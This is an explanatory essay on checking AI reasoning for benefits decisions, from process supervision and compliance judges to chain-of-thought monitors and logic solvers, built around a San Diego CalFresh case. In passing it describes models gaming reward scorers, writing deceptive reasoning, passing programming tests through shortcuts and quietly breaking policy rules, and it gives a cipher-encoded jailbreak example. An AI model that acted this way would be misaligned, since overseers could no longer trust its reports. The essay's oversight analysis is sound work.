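In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should supervise how an AI system works rather than the results it produces. Ought, a research organisation, was then working on AI for literature reviews. In its terms, a process-based system breaks a task into steps that people understand and trains each step directly, while an outcome-based system trains everything at once on the final result. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they had no record of similar launches.

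Ought's argument applies well to public agencies. Good data on outcomes often arrive late or never, and an agency that wrongly ends a benefit may not find out if the person doesn't appeal. Outcome measures can also be gamed. If software were scored on how few of its decisions were overturned at hearings, it could do well by ending benefits for people who rarely request a hearing.

Ought also wanted to limit how much of a system's intermediate work is unreadable, as do later proposals to keep models' reasoning in plain text. But it saw a strong incentive to do the opposite, because training a whole system on one overall measure almost always improves that measure, even though the parts then lose their separate meanings. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, process-based supervision is now also called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Under MONA, a system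 earns reward when an overseer approves of a step in advance, and later results don't add to that reward.

### Scoring each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of process supervision, and it used competition mathematics. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them convincing solutions that reached a wrong answer, because those were the most informative to label. The researchers collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

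They used the labels to train a **process reward model**, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. An income calculation with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 would score 0.16, and a reviewer could see from the step scores where to look. The **outcome reward model** they compared it with was trained only on whether final answers were right.

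Each reward model then picked the best of many solutions to 500 problems kept out of training. The process model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, and it beat both the outcome model and a majority vote at every number of solutions tested. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the majority vote. Because the two models had been trained on different data, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, and process supervision again did better.

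Current models far exceed these scores, but outcome grading still gives full credit for a right answer reached by wrong steps. The San Diego man was ineligible, so a model that ended his benefit because of his zip code would have earned full marks. Lightman and colleagues also suggested that process supervision would make reasoning more interpretable, because it rewards steps that people endorse. Their experiment did not test this, since they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

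Human labels are expensive, so newer work tries to do without them. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a language model to mark each step +1, 0 or −1, and to mark down any later step that relies on a wrong one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checking model only for correctly judging whether the final outcome is right, on the theory that this forces it to learn to check the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when developers train a model on scores for the steps it writes, the model can learn to exploit quirks in the scorer without reasoning any better.

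Attempts to score legal reasoning step by step show how hard it is to specify a good legal step. *LexReward* (2026) uses a model to check that premises come before conclusions, that no essential step is missing, and that the source supports each inference. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewards a model according to the share of its cited statutes that exist. *JPO* (2026), which predicts criminal judgments, rewards a model for including four stages of reasoning and for keeping the facts, legal articles and charge consistent. It estimates that consistency partly from which facts and articles appear together in past cases, so an unusual but correct argument could score badly. Checking that statutes exist also doesn't catch a real citation used to support a wrong conclusion, such as citing the genuine $1,354 limit for a household entitled to the higher one.

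### Teaching a model the written policy

Step scoring teaches a model what good reasoning looks like, but the model may still have to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules themselves, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. The rules were OpenAI's safety policies on what a model may help with, and training had four stages:

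1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave the model prompts together with the relevant policy text, and collected chains of thought that referred to the policy. A reward model that could see the policy filtered out poor examples.
3. It removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answers. The model thus had to learn the policy's content as well as how to apply it.
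4. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the training strengthens those that earn more reward. The reward model again had access to the policy.

OpenAI supervised the process in the third stage and only the outcome in the fourth. According to the technical paper on the method, the reward model did not see the chain of thought in the fourth stage because rewarding the text directly might teach a model to write deceptive reasoning.

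In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple cipher. The model decodes it, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all four now obsolete, while refusing fewer harmless requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) kept the method of removing the policy text but replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response, one of which gives only general guidance.

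A model can recite a policy without following it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six ordinary models of up to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning from seven reasoning models. The six models learned the style of reasoning but sometimes still gave unsafe answers, which the researchers traced to habits from before the training. When they sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept the one that least resembled the original model internally, successful attacks fell by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. OpenAI's models learned from their own reasoning instead of another model's, so the result may not carry over to them.

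A benefits agency could train a model on the CalFresh manual in the same way, but the income limits change every October. A model trained in August 2020 might keep using the $2,082 limit long after it expired. For figures like these, it would be safer to give the model the current rule with each case and record which version it received.

### A model trained by a compliance judge

*Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2026) presents CALLM, the most developed system for compliance work. CALLM was built to check companies' statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act, which requires companies to describe how they deal with the risk of slavery in their operations and supply chains. The model is given a sentence, the text around it and the rules for one criterion, such as whether the company's principal governing body approved the statement. It writes a justification and then answers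 yes or no.

Legal experts had already turned nine criteria into short "key rules", with examples of text that does and does not count. The training data came from a collection of 5,731 annotated statements. For each training case, the model, which has only 3 billion parameters, writes several responses, and each response earns

R = R_format + R_tags + R_correct + R_judge

where every term is between 0 and 1. The first two terms reward a tidy layout, and the third is 1 if the answer matches the experts' label. The last comes from a separate language model, the judge, which reads the key rules, the justification and the answer. It gives one score for accuracy, clarity, fidelity to the rules, consistency, use of evidence and signs of self-checking. Training then favours responses that did better than the others for the same case, so the layout terms stop mattering once every response has the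 right layout.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over the nine criteria. Xu and colleagues trained CALLM only on Australian statements.

| Model | Australia | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4o, given three examples | 0.617 | 0.573 | 0.614 |
| Same small model, trained without the judge | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0.589 |
| CALLM | 0.639 | 0.620 | 0.617 |

The third row is the most informative comparison, because its model and training data are the same as CALLM's. Adding the judge raised the Australian score by 0.08. CALLM's lead over GPT-4o is small, and GPT-4o did better on five of the nine criteria, including approval. Both large models are well behind current ones.

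This gain contrasts with an early trial using GPT-4 and Llama 2. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) asked models whether passages in financial reports met accounting requirements, and compared the answers with labels from auditors at PwC Germany. The models did better when they only had to pick an answer than when they also had to explain it. Asking an untrained model for reasons can thus lower accuracy, but CALLM suggests that training a model on the reasons can raise it.

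The evidence that CALLM's justifications are better is mixed. The judge gave them an average score of 0.74, against 0.53 for GPT-4o's, but CALLM was trained to score well with that same judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls this kind of evaluation circular and recommends using a different judge or human reviewers. Xu and colleagues also asked five volunteers, two of whom knew the field, to compare 54 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each one. The volunteers preferred CALLM's response in 200 of the 270 votes.

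The judge can miss errors in a justification, as two published examples show. In one, CALLM accepted a statement approved by "the boards of the three reporting entities", although the experts had labelled it non-compliant. The judge flagged that the justification skipped the conditions for joint approval, but still scored it 0.5. In the other, CALLM correctly accepted a passage about investigating breaches of a company's code of conduct, but its justification described the company as handling existing slavery cases, which the quoted passage doesn't mention. The judge scored that justification 0.9.

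Xu and colleagues intend the justifications as drafts for a human verifier, not as explanations of why the model answered as it did. The verifier reviews each rule and makes the final decision. On that view, a justification can be useful even if it is unfaithful, because the verifier tests it against the law and the company's statement.

### Agents that audit their own steps

An **agent** is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up a payment record or sending a notice, and use the results in its next step. Mistakes matter more in an agent because it may store an unsupported guess and rely on it many steps later. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVER, a system that checks reasoning before the agent acts on it.

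SAVER first has the model answer from four "personas", one of which might start from the evidence and another from assumptions. It selects two answers whose reasoning differs in structure, so that it doesn't check the same mistake twice. An auditing prompt then tests every step against the question, the earlier steps and the available evidence. The audit covers six faults: a missing assumption, an unmet precondition, an unjustified inference, circular reasoning, a contradiction and an overgeneralisation. For each fault found, it specifies what would count as a repair. The model edits only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats until the audit finds no more faults, up to a limit of ten times.

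In one example, a persona estimated that an arena had 3,700 seats because similar arenas had between 3,500 and 4,000. The audit flagged the guess, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a retrieved document. Yuan and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents:

| Method | Faults per answer | Answers with no faults | Exactly right answers |
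|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1.98 | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 1.33 | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without repair | 1.56 | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 0.37 | 81.4% | 43.7% |

Repair made the reasoning much cleaner but did not make the answers more accurate. The test also identifies faults using SAVER's own auditing procedure, so it favours a system that keeps editing its reasoning until it passes that procedure. Yuan and colleagues call the cleaner reasoning "faithful", but they measure whether evidence supports each step, and a well-supported step may not have influenced the answer.

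In the San Diego case, such an audit could flag the 14 hours of work a week as an estimate and require a reference to what the man had reported. It would accept the unemployment payments because an official report supports them, even if that report belonged to someone else.

### What reading the reasoning adds

CALLM's judge and SAVER's audit check whether reasoning is sound. A supervisor may instead want to use the reasoning to find out what the model is doing. **Monitorability** is how well a monitor, often another language model, can predict properties of the model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought.

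OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) uses three kinds of test to measure this. In intervention tests, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether the change affected the answer. In process tests, the monitor must say whether the model used a particular method. In outcome-property tests, it must say whether the result has some feature, such as a shortcut that passes a programming test without solving the problem. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

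OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Most of the models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but this required more computation. Results for newer models, measured in 2026, are less encouraging.

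An intervention test needs a correction, because some runs would have given the hinted answer anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses

score = min( share of hinted successes that the monitor attributes to the hint / R, 1 )

where R is the smallest share of those successes that the hint must have caused. Suppose a hint raises the share of runs with the hinted answer from 20% to 80%. At least 60 of those 80 points come from the hint, so R is 0.75. A monitor that attributes 60% of the hinted answers to the hint scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. Unlike OpenAI's score, this one gives full marks to a monitor that blames the hint every time, so a reader also needs to know its rate of false alarms.

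Checking a long record of an agent's actions against ten policies can mean reading it ten times. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite each of 900 agent runs as a short ledger of actions and outcomes, and another check policies against the ledger alone. On one benchmark's policies that combined several facts, a 12-billion-parameter model reading ledgers reached an AUC of 0.777, against 0.713 for a 31-billion-parameter model reading the full runs. But the ledgers sometimes left out evidence from long documents and messages, and an auditor who sees only the ledger cannot tell what is missing.

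### The San Diego decision as a written justification

Federal rules require a notice ending food benefits to explain the reason "in easily understandable language", according to eCFR's *Notice of adverse action*. The reason can be very short. A hearing decision from the Connecticut Department of Social Services (2022) quotes a notice that said only that the household's monthly gross income "is more than the limit for this program". Hearing decisions are a better model for written reasoning. In another case, the department numbered its findings, identified the source of each and showed its calculation: $540 a week in unemployment benefit, times 4.3, is $2,322, which is over the limit of $1,986.

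A good justification in the San Diego case would follow the same pattern:

1. **Selection:** what brought the case up for review, including any risk score.
2. **Household:** one person, with a reference to the case file.
3. **Unemployment benefit:** $900.00 every two weeks, from the payment report of June 11. Multiplied by 2.167, this is $1,950.30 a month.
4. **Earnings:** $12.00 an hour for an expected 14 hours a week, or $728.11 a month. The hours are an estimate based on what the man reported.
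5. **Countable income:** California's regulations list unemployment compensation as unearned income, so both amounts count. The total is $2,678.41.
6. **Limit:** $2,082.00, in force from October 2019 to September 2020. The ordinary limit of $1,354.00 is lower, so the choice between them does not affect the result.
7. **Result:** the income is $596.41 over the higher limit, and the benefit ends on July 31.

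The fifth step would have answered the man's main objection before he asked for a hearing. The table shows how much this account would help with the five audit questions if it were faithful.

| Question | What the account shows | What the auditor must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The figures, their sources and which are estimates | The payment report and the man's own account |
| Rule | The limit, its dates and the rule on unemployment benefit | The regulations themselves |
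| Inference | Every calculation and comparison | The arithmetic |
| Cause | Why the agency picked the case and what decided it | Whether the account is complete and faithful |
| Integrity | Nothing | Whether anyone has changed the text since June |

The answer about cause would be the most valuable. If the imagined scoring software had picked the man, a faithful first step would state that his score was over the cut-off and that the software found the income-based reason afterwards.

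An auditor cannot tell from the model's account alone whether it has been altered or replaced. If an employee changed the hours in August and then asked the model for its reasoning again, the new text would match the altered file.

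## Logic solvers that check or make the decision

An auditor who received the seven-step justification for San Diego would still have to redo the arithmetic and look up the regulations. Some researchers would give this work to a **logic solver**, a program that determines what follows from a set of exact statements. They think language models read documents well but draw conclusions unreliably, so a model should only translate the rules and facts of a case from ordinary language into logic, a step called **formalisation**. The solver then determines whether the conclusion follows.

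Most current systems use an **SMT solver** (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. The same program can test **entailment**, the relation in which a conclusion must be true whenever the premises and rules are true. To do this, one adds the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a conflict. For the man in San Diego, the conditions would be:

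1. A one-person household with an income over $2,082 is ineligible.
2. This one-person household has an income of $2,678.41.
3. This household is eligible.

These three lines cannot all be true, so the solver reports that they are unsatisfiable. This proves that ineligibility follows from the first two. The solver can also return an **unsatisfiable core**, a subset of the conditions that conflict on their own. If the file contained another 200 facts about the man, the core would still be these three lines, and an auditor could check them by hand.

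*Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, argues for this approach on the general ground that checking a result is often much easier than finding it. They asked Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime. It first answered yes, and when they pressed for proof it produced a certificate that anyone can verify with modest arithmetic, so it no longer mattered how the model had found the answer. Bowers and Ludäscher want AI systems to supply such evidence with every answer, particularly where an organisation depends on an opaque model that it can't easily replace. Legal evidence is harder to check. In their other example, Claude extracted 40 arguments from four Supreme Court briefs and mapped which ones attacked or supported each other. A short program could confirm that the map was well formed, but only a lawyer could confirm that it was accurate.

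A solver can make a decision or check one that something else made. If it makes the decision, its record of the rules it applied also accurately describes what caused the outcome. If it only checks the decision, a pass shows that the decision is justified but not what caused it, as would be the case with the scoring software imagined for San Diego.

### Two early programs that explained themselves

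The idea is much older than language models. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule that needed the answer, the three conditions of that rule it had already established, and its current goal, which was to determine the category of the organism. Typing WHY again showed that the category would help to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see how the program had established a condition. For one of the three, it displayed the rule it had used and the certainty attached to it. For another, it displayed "You said so" and the question number.

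In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN generated its explanations. During each consultation, the program built a tree of its goals that recorded every rule it tried, whether the rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The programmers had built all the rules from 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English automatically. Its explanations were therefore printouts of the rules that had run, whereas a language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to show the process that produced its answer.

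*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into rules in the programming language Prolog. Under one rule, simplified here, a person is a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect to a parent who was a citizen or settled there. In a sample session, a user asks whether Peter, born on May 3, 1983, was a citizen on January 16, 1984. The program prompts the user for information about Peter's father. When the user asks why that matters, it prints the chain of rules leading from the father to Peter. It then confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1.1 and, on request, shows how it reached that conclusion.

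The researchers assumed that vague conditions were met and stated them in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", so an official could see which judgment remained. They also assumed that most exceptions did not apply unless the program could show that they did. This is reasonable only when the file is complete. In a benefits office, such a program would wrongly refuse a claimant whose exemption nobody had recorded, even though its proof would be valid.

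Experts had to write every rule in both systems by hand, and users had to type in every fact. Language models can now do both jobs in minutes, but they make translation mistakes that a solver cannot detect.

### Turning a policy into a policy model

Amazon Web Services sells the best-documented current system, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which companies can use to check a chatbot's answers against a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how ARc works and reports tests of it.

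ARc first turns the policy into a **policy model**, which consists of typed variables and logical rules. It splits the document into passages, and a language model finds the statements in each passage that logic can express. The language model then writes variables, such as the true-or-false "isLowSeason", describes each in plain words, and writes rules that connect them. ARc sends any errors, such as bad syntax, back to the language model for repair. It then combines the results from the passages, merging variables with nearly the same description and giving separate names to variables that share a name but differ in meaning.

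People can then vet the result. ARc warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. It uses fixed templates to translate the rules back into English, so that no language model can garble them. It also runs test questions, some of which the solver generates by exploring what the rules allow. An and colleagues acknowledge that reading all the rules becomes difficult when there are many. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

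An agency has to do this only once for each version of a policy. Most earlier systems translated the rules again for every question, so nobody could review the translation beforehand.

### What the solver can conclude

To check an answer, ARc has language models translate the question and answer three times into a premise, which holds the stated facts, and a conclusion. The solver then checks whether the translations have the same logical meaning. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, ARc returns no judgment on the answer and shows the user two conflicting translations, with a situation in which one would be true and the other false.

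If the translations agree, the solver tests them against the policy model M. In the table, ⊨ means "entails", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The examples use a small policy model in which total income is earnings plus unemployment benefit, and a one-person household with a total income above $2,082 a month is ineligible.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | He earns $728.11 and receives $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, and his total income is $728.11. |
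| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | He earns $728.11 and receives $1,950.30, so he is eligible. |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | He earns $728.11 and receives $1,950.30, so he is ineligible. |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows | He earns $728.11, so he is ineligible. |

For the first three verdicts, ARc returns the rules responsible, which another program can use to verify the result. For the last, it returns two scenarios, one in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. In the example, the scenarios would differ in how much unemployment benefit he receives.

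The Impossible example is close to what the man in San Diego argued, since he had heard that unemployment benefit would not count. ARc would identify the rule that counts it, which is the rule he needed to dispute. But if the language model had invented that rule while translating the regulations, ARc would have given the same verdict and appeared to prove it.

An and colleagues illustrate the system with a park's admission policy. The regular fee is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. People over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with $1 credits, which cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five. Using credits caps the visitor's discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it is not.

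| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| After paying $15 of it with credits that cost $9 | | $32.125 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Using credits brings the price down to six cents under budget, although it looks like a bad deal because it reduces the discount. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both accepted the chatbot's answer and gave plausible reasons for it. ARc did not accept it, and one of its scenarios showed the purchase of 15 credits.

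ARc's verdict of Satisfiable was too mild. The senior asked whether there was any way to get in, and there was, so "no" was wrong. The translation treated buying credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, so the solver found that "no" could be true or false. The verdict was still enough to stop the answer, but the result depends heavily on how a language model phrases the question in logic.

### What 99.4% soundness means

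Amazon advertises ARc as more than 99% sound. The figure comes from a test on 563 question-answer pairs about 59 documents. The correct answers came from an existing dataset, and the researchers made nearly all the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and used policy models that nobody had vetted.

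Of the 1,131 decisions about correct answers, ARc approved 169. This is its recall, 14.9%. Of the 558 decisions about incorrect answers, it approved 10. An and colleagues define soundness as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

Soundness here means only that wrong approvals are rare among all decisions, whereas in logic a sound method never proves anything false. A system that refused everything would score 100%. ARc approved 179 answers, and 5.6% of those approvals were wrong. That percentage matters more than the soundness score to an auditor looking at an approved decision. It also depends on the share of submitted answers that are correct, which was two-thirds in this test. If only half had been correct and ARc had made errors at the same rates, about 11% of its approvals would have been wrong.

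An and colleagues compared ARc with several other methods, including language models that simply read the policy and judged the answer:

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
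| Three model judges must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 6.6% | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

With one translation, ARc's approvals were no more reliable than those of a model judge. Requiring three translations to agree made them more reliable but nearly halved the number of correct answers approved. The judge with extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, approved almost four times as many answers as ARc, and a slightly larger share of its approvals were wrong. Newer models have since overtaken Sonnet 4.5, but better models should improve ARc's translations too, so the test doesn't show which approach will be more accurate. ARc's clearer advantage is that its approvals come with the premise, the conclusion and the rules used, which an auditor can recheck without trusting the model.

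*LINC* (2023) was an influential earlier system of the same type. According to *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), a language model translates the premises and conclusion into logic, a program called Prover9 determines what follows, and the system takes a majority vote over ten attempts. In Amazon's test, LINC made only one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with five for ARc. In the original LINC experiments, the system's mistakes differed greatly from those of models reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that running both and comparing their answers would catch more errors than running either alone.

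An and colleagues accept that their measure rewards abstaining, so they also report recall. They defend the low recall with three arguments. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. A wrong approval, such as telling a customer that she qualifies for a 0% loan, does more harm than an unnecessary refusal. After a refusal, the chatbot can also revise its answer using ARc's feedback or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that ARc approved from 9% to 46%.

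The last argument is weaker than it looks, because ARc itself judged the revised answers. In a similar experiment on the original dataset, the share it approved rose from 10.5% to 23.6% over ten rounds, but the panel of three model judges rejected roughly two in five of those approved answers. The panel often rejects correct answers, so ARc was not necessarily wrong that often, but some revisions may have satisfied ARc without improving the answer. However, in a test of repeated revision on 14 questions that the documents could not answer, ARc ended up approving one answer, while the panel approved nine and three other methods approved all 14.

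A benefits agency that used ARc to check its decisions would face a different trade-off from a chatbot's owner. At 14.9% recall, about 85 of every 100 correct decisions would go to a caseworker. That might be acceptable for notices that end someone's food benefit, because wrongly approving one does serious harm. It would be worse for new applications, because families would wait longer for money they are entitled to. The agency could probably do better by having people correct the policy model first, as An and colleagues found with an airline's refund policy.

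Other ways of checking translations have produced a similar pattern. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling test each rule on concrete examples. One puzzle states that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model might mistranslate this as "there is some type that they don't both repair". To catch such errors, the system has the model write an example that should break the rule, such as both of them repairing televisions. If the solver finds that the translated rule allows the example, the translation or the example must be wrong. With GPT-4, the method verified 21.7% of its answers to questions from law school admission tests. Of those, 94% matched the official answers, and all were right after the researchers corrected mistakes in the dataset.

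### Checking a chain of thought step by step

ARc checks a finished answer. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply the same idea to each step of a model's written reasoning. For every step, their system does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into logic. If it fails repeatedly, the system marks the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver checks whether the earlier steps contradict the new one. If they do, the system reports a contradiction.
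3. The solver checks whether the earlier steps entail the new one. If they do, the system accepts it.
4. If neither is the case, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. The solver checks that this premise fits with the earlier steps and is enough to make the new step follow. If no premise works, the system reports the step as ungrounded.

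In one example, a boy called Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. Under the rules, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. A model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify, and that Charlie therefore qualifies. The first step follows from his year of birth only if the system adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The second step uses a different age limit from the rules, but it still follows from them because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. If the model had written that Charlie was at most 15, the first step would not have followed.

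An auditor can use the list of added premises to see what a conclusion depends on. Suppose a model went straight from the San Diego man's $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit to a total income of $2,678.41. The system would have to add the premise that unemployment benefit counts as income, which is the point the man contested.

However, a language model supplies the missing premises, and it can make them up. Feng and colleagues used another model to review them. On questions about US tax law, that model classified 93.5% of the premises attributed to the document as supported by it, and 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. An auditor would therefore need to check the listed premises.

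Few reasoning chains pass the full test. On the tax questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reasoning, 15.2% passed, and 87.0% of those reached the right answer. The model was right on 80.0% of all the questions, so a pass is mildly reassuring. A failure means very little, because these figures imply that about 79% of the failed chains also had the right answer. When the researchers showed the model the faults in its reasoning and let it try again, the pass rate rose to 25.2%, and 85.5% of the passing chains were right. On a simpler set of logic puzzles, 45.2% passed at the first attempt and 94.1% of those were right, so the method does better when the text is already close to logic.

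The most common fault was an ungrounded step, where the model assumed something it could not support. Identifying that step may be more useful to an auditor than a verdict on the whole chain, because a caseworker could look up one unsupported assumption much faster than review the entire case.

### The CalFresh rules in a solver

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built their system to check the legal grounds in notices like the one from San Diego. They had OpenAI's o1 model translate the state's CalFresh regulations into rules, each stored with its citation. The income rule became

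Implies(GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(Applicant_Eligible))

which makes anyone over the limit ineligible, under section 63-409.111. For each case, the model also translated the reason in the notice, using the same vocabulary as the rules. The system then added the facts from the hearing decision and the outcome that the county had announced, and the solver determined whether everything could hold together. If not, it returned an unsatisfiable core, and the system listed the regulations in it.

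The San Diego notice passed. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed its outcome to "eligible" and kept the reason, to test whether the system could detect a bad notice. The solver found the conflict and pointed to section 63-409.111. They did the same with 50 hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver gave the expected result in nine of the ten student cases and in all 40 others.

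It was less precise about which regulation was violated, with F1 scores for its citations ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the cores consistently included the right regulation, so the low scores must come mainly from extra regulations. If every income core included the right one, an F1 of 0.51 would mean that about two in three of the regulations cited were irrelevant. Part of the problem is that a conflict can have more than one core. If the rules listed the $1,354 and $2,082 limits separately, the man's income would exceed both, and the solver could correctly return either.

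Reversing the outcome makes an unusually easy test, since a county is unlikely to tell someone that he keeps his benefit because his income is too high. Real notices more often go wrong in other ways, for example by applying last year's limit, leaving out income that the household is allowed to deduct, or giving a reason too vague to check. The study doesn't show how many of these errors the system would catch. It used cases that rested on a single regulation, so that the right citation would be clear, and acknowledges that real cases often involve several.

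Another weakness is that the system checks only whether the notice conflicts with the rules, while ARc's Valid verdict requires the conclusion to follow from them. Suppose the man's income had been $728.11 and the county had still ended his benefit for excess income. The published rule makes people over the limit ineligible but does not make people under it eligible, so a solver using that rule alone would find no conflict and pass the wrongful notice. ARc would return Satisfiable, and the notice would not be approved. An agency could fix this by requiring that the facts and the cited rule together entail the outcome. Even then, the solver could not determine which of the two income limits the notice referred to.

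### Proofs about the checker

A solver can also act as a gate that an AI agent must pass before it does something irreversible, such as ending a benefit. *NOMOS* (2026) explains that developers want such gates because an agent that has only read the policy may complete its task but quietly break a rule. People who write gates by hand also have to maintain them all. Several recent systems therefore have a language model write the gates from the policy, which raises the question of who checks them.

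Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, address this with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A language model first writes a formal specification of each rule. It then writes a program that tests whether an agent is following the rule, and a proof that the program meets the specification on every possible input. Lean checks the proof, so a person only needs to confirm that the specification matches the written policy and doesn't have to read the program's code.

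While an agent works, the system reads the values it needs from the agent's reasoning and actions and runs the programs on them. For example, one rule for an online shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method, so a program compares the refund's destination with that method before the refund is sent. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer. Checks normally run in parallel with the agent's reasoning, so they cause almost no delay unless they find a fault, but actions that change records have to wait for approval.

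Bhat and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a telephone company. The agent, a small model (Qwen3-30B), scored 32.17% on its own and 87.70% with Python checks that people had validated. With checks that the system generated and proved in Lean, the agent scored 83.77%, so it achieved most of the improvement without anyone reviewing the code.

Checks based on the written policy alone raised the score to 42.11%, only a small part of this gain. The researchers got larger improvements by studying the agent's failures and adding rules the policy had left out, and then by adding checks based on each user's request. In one case, the policy let the agent add up to 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the task required exactly 2 GB. Proving that a program matches the written policy can't show that the policy is incomplete.

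It also cannot reveal a wrong input. The researchers found no errors in the values that the system took from 14,600 agent actions, but those values were already structured. Extracting a monthly income from a scanned payslip or a remark at a hearing is much harder. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a similar system for agents, states that its guarantees hold relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

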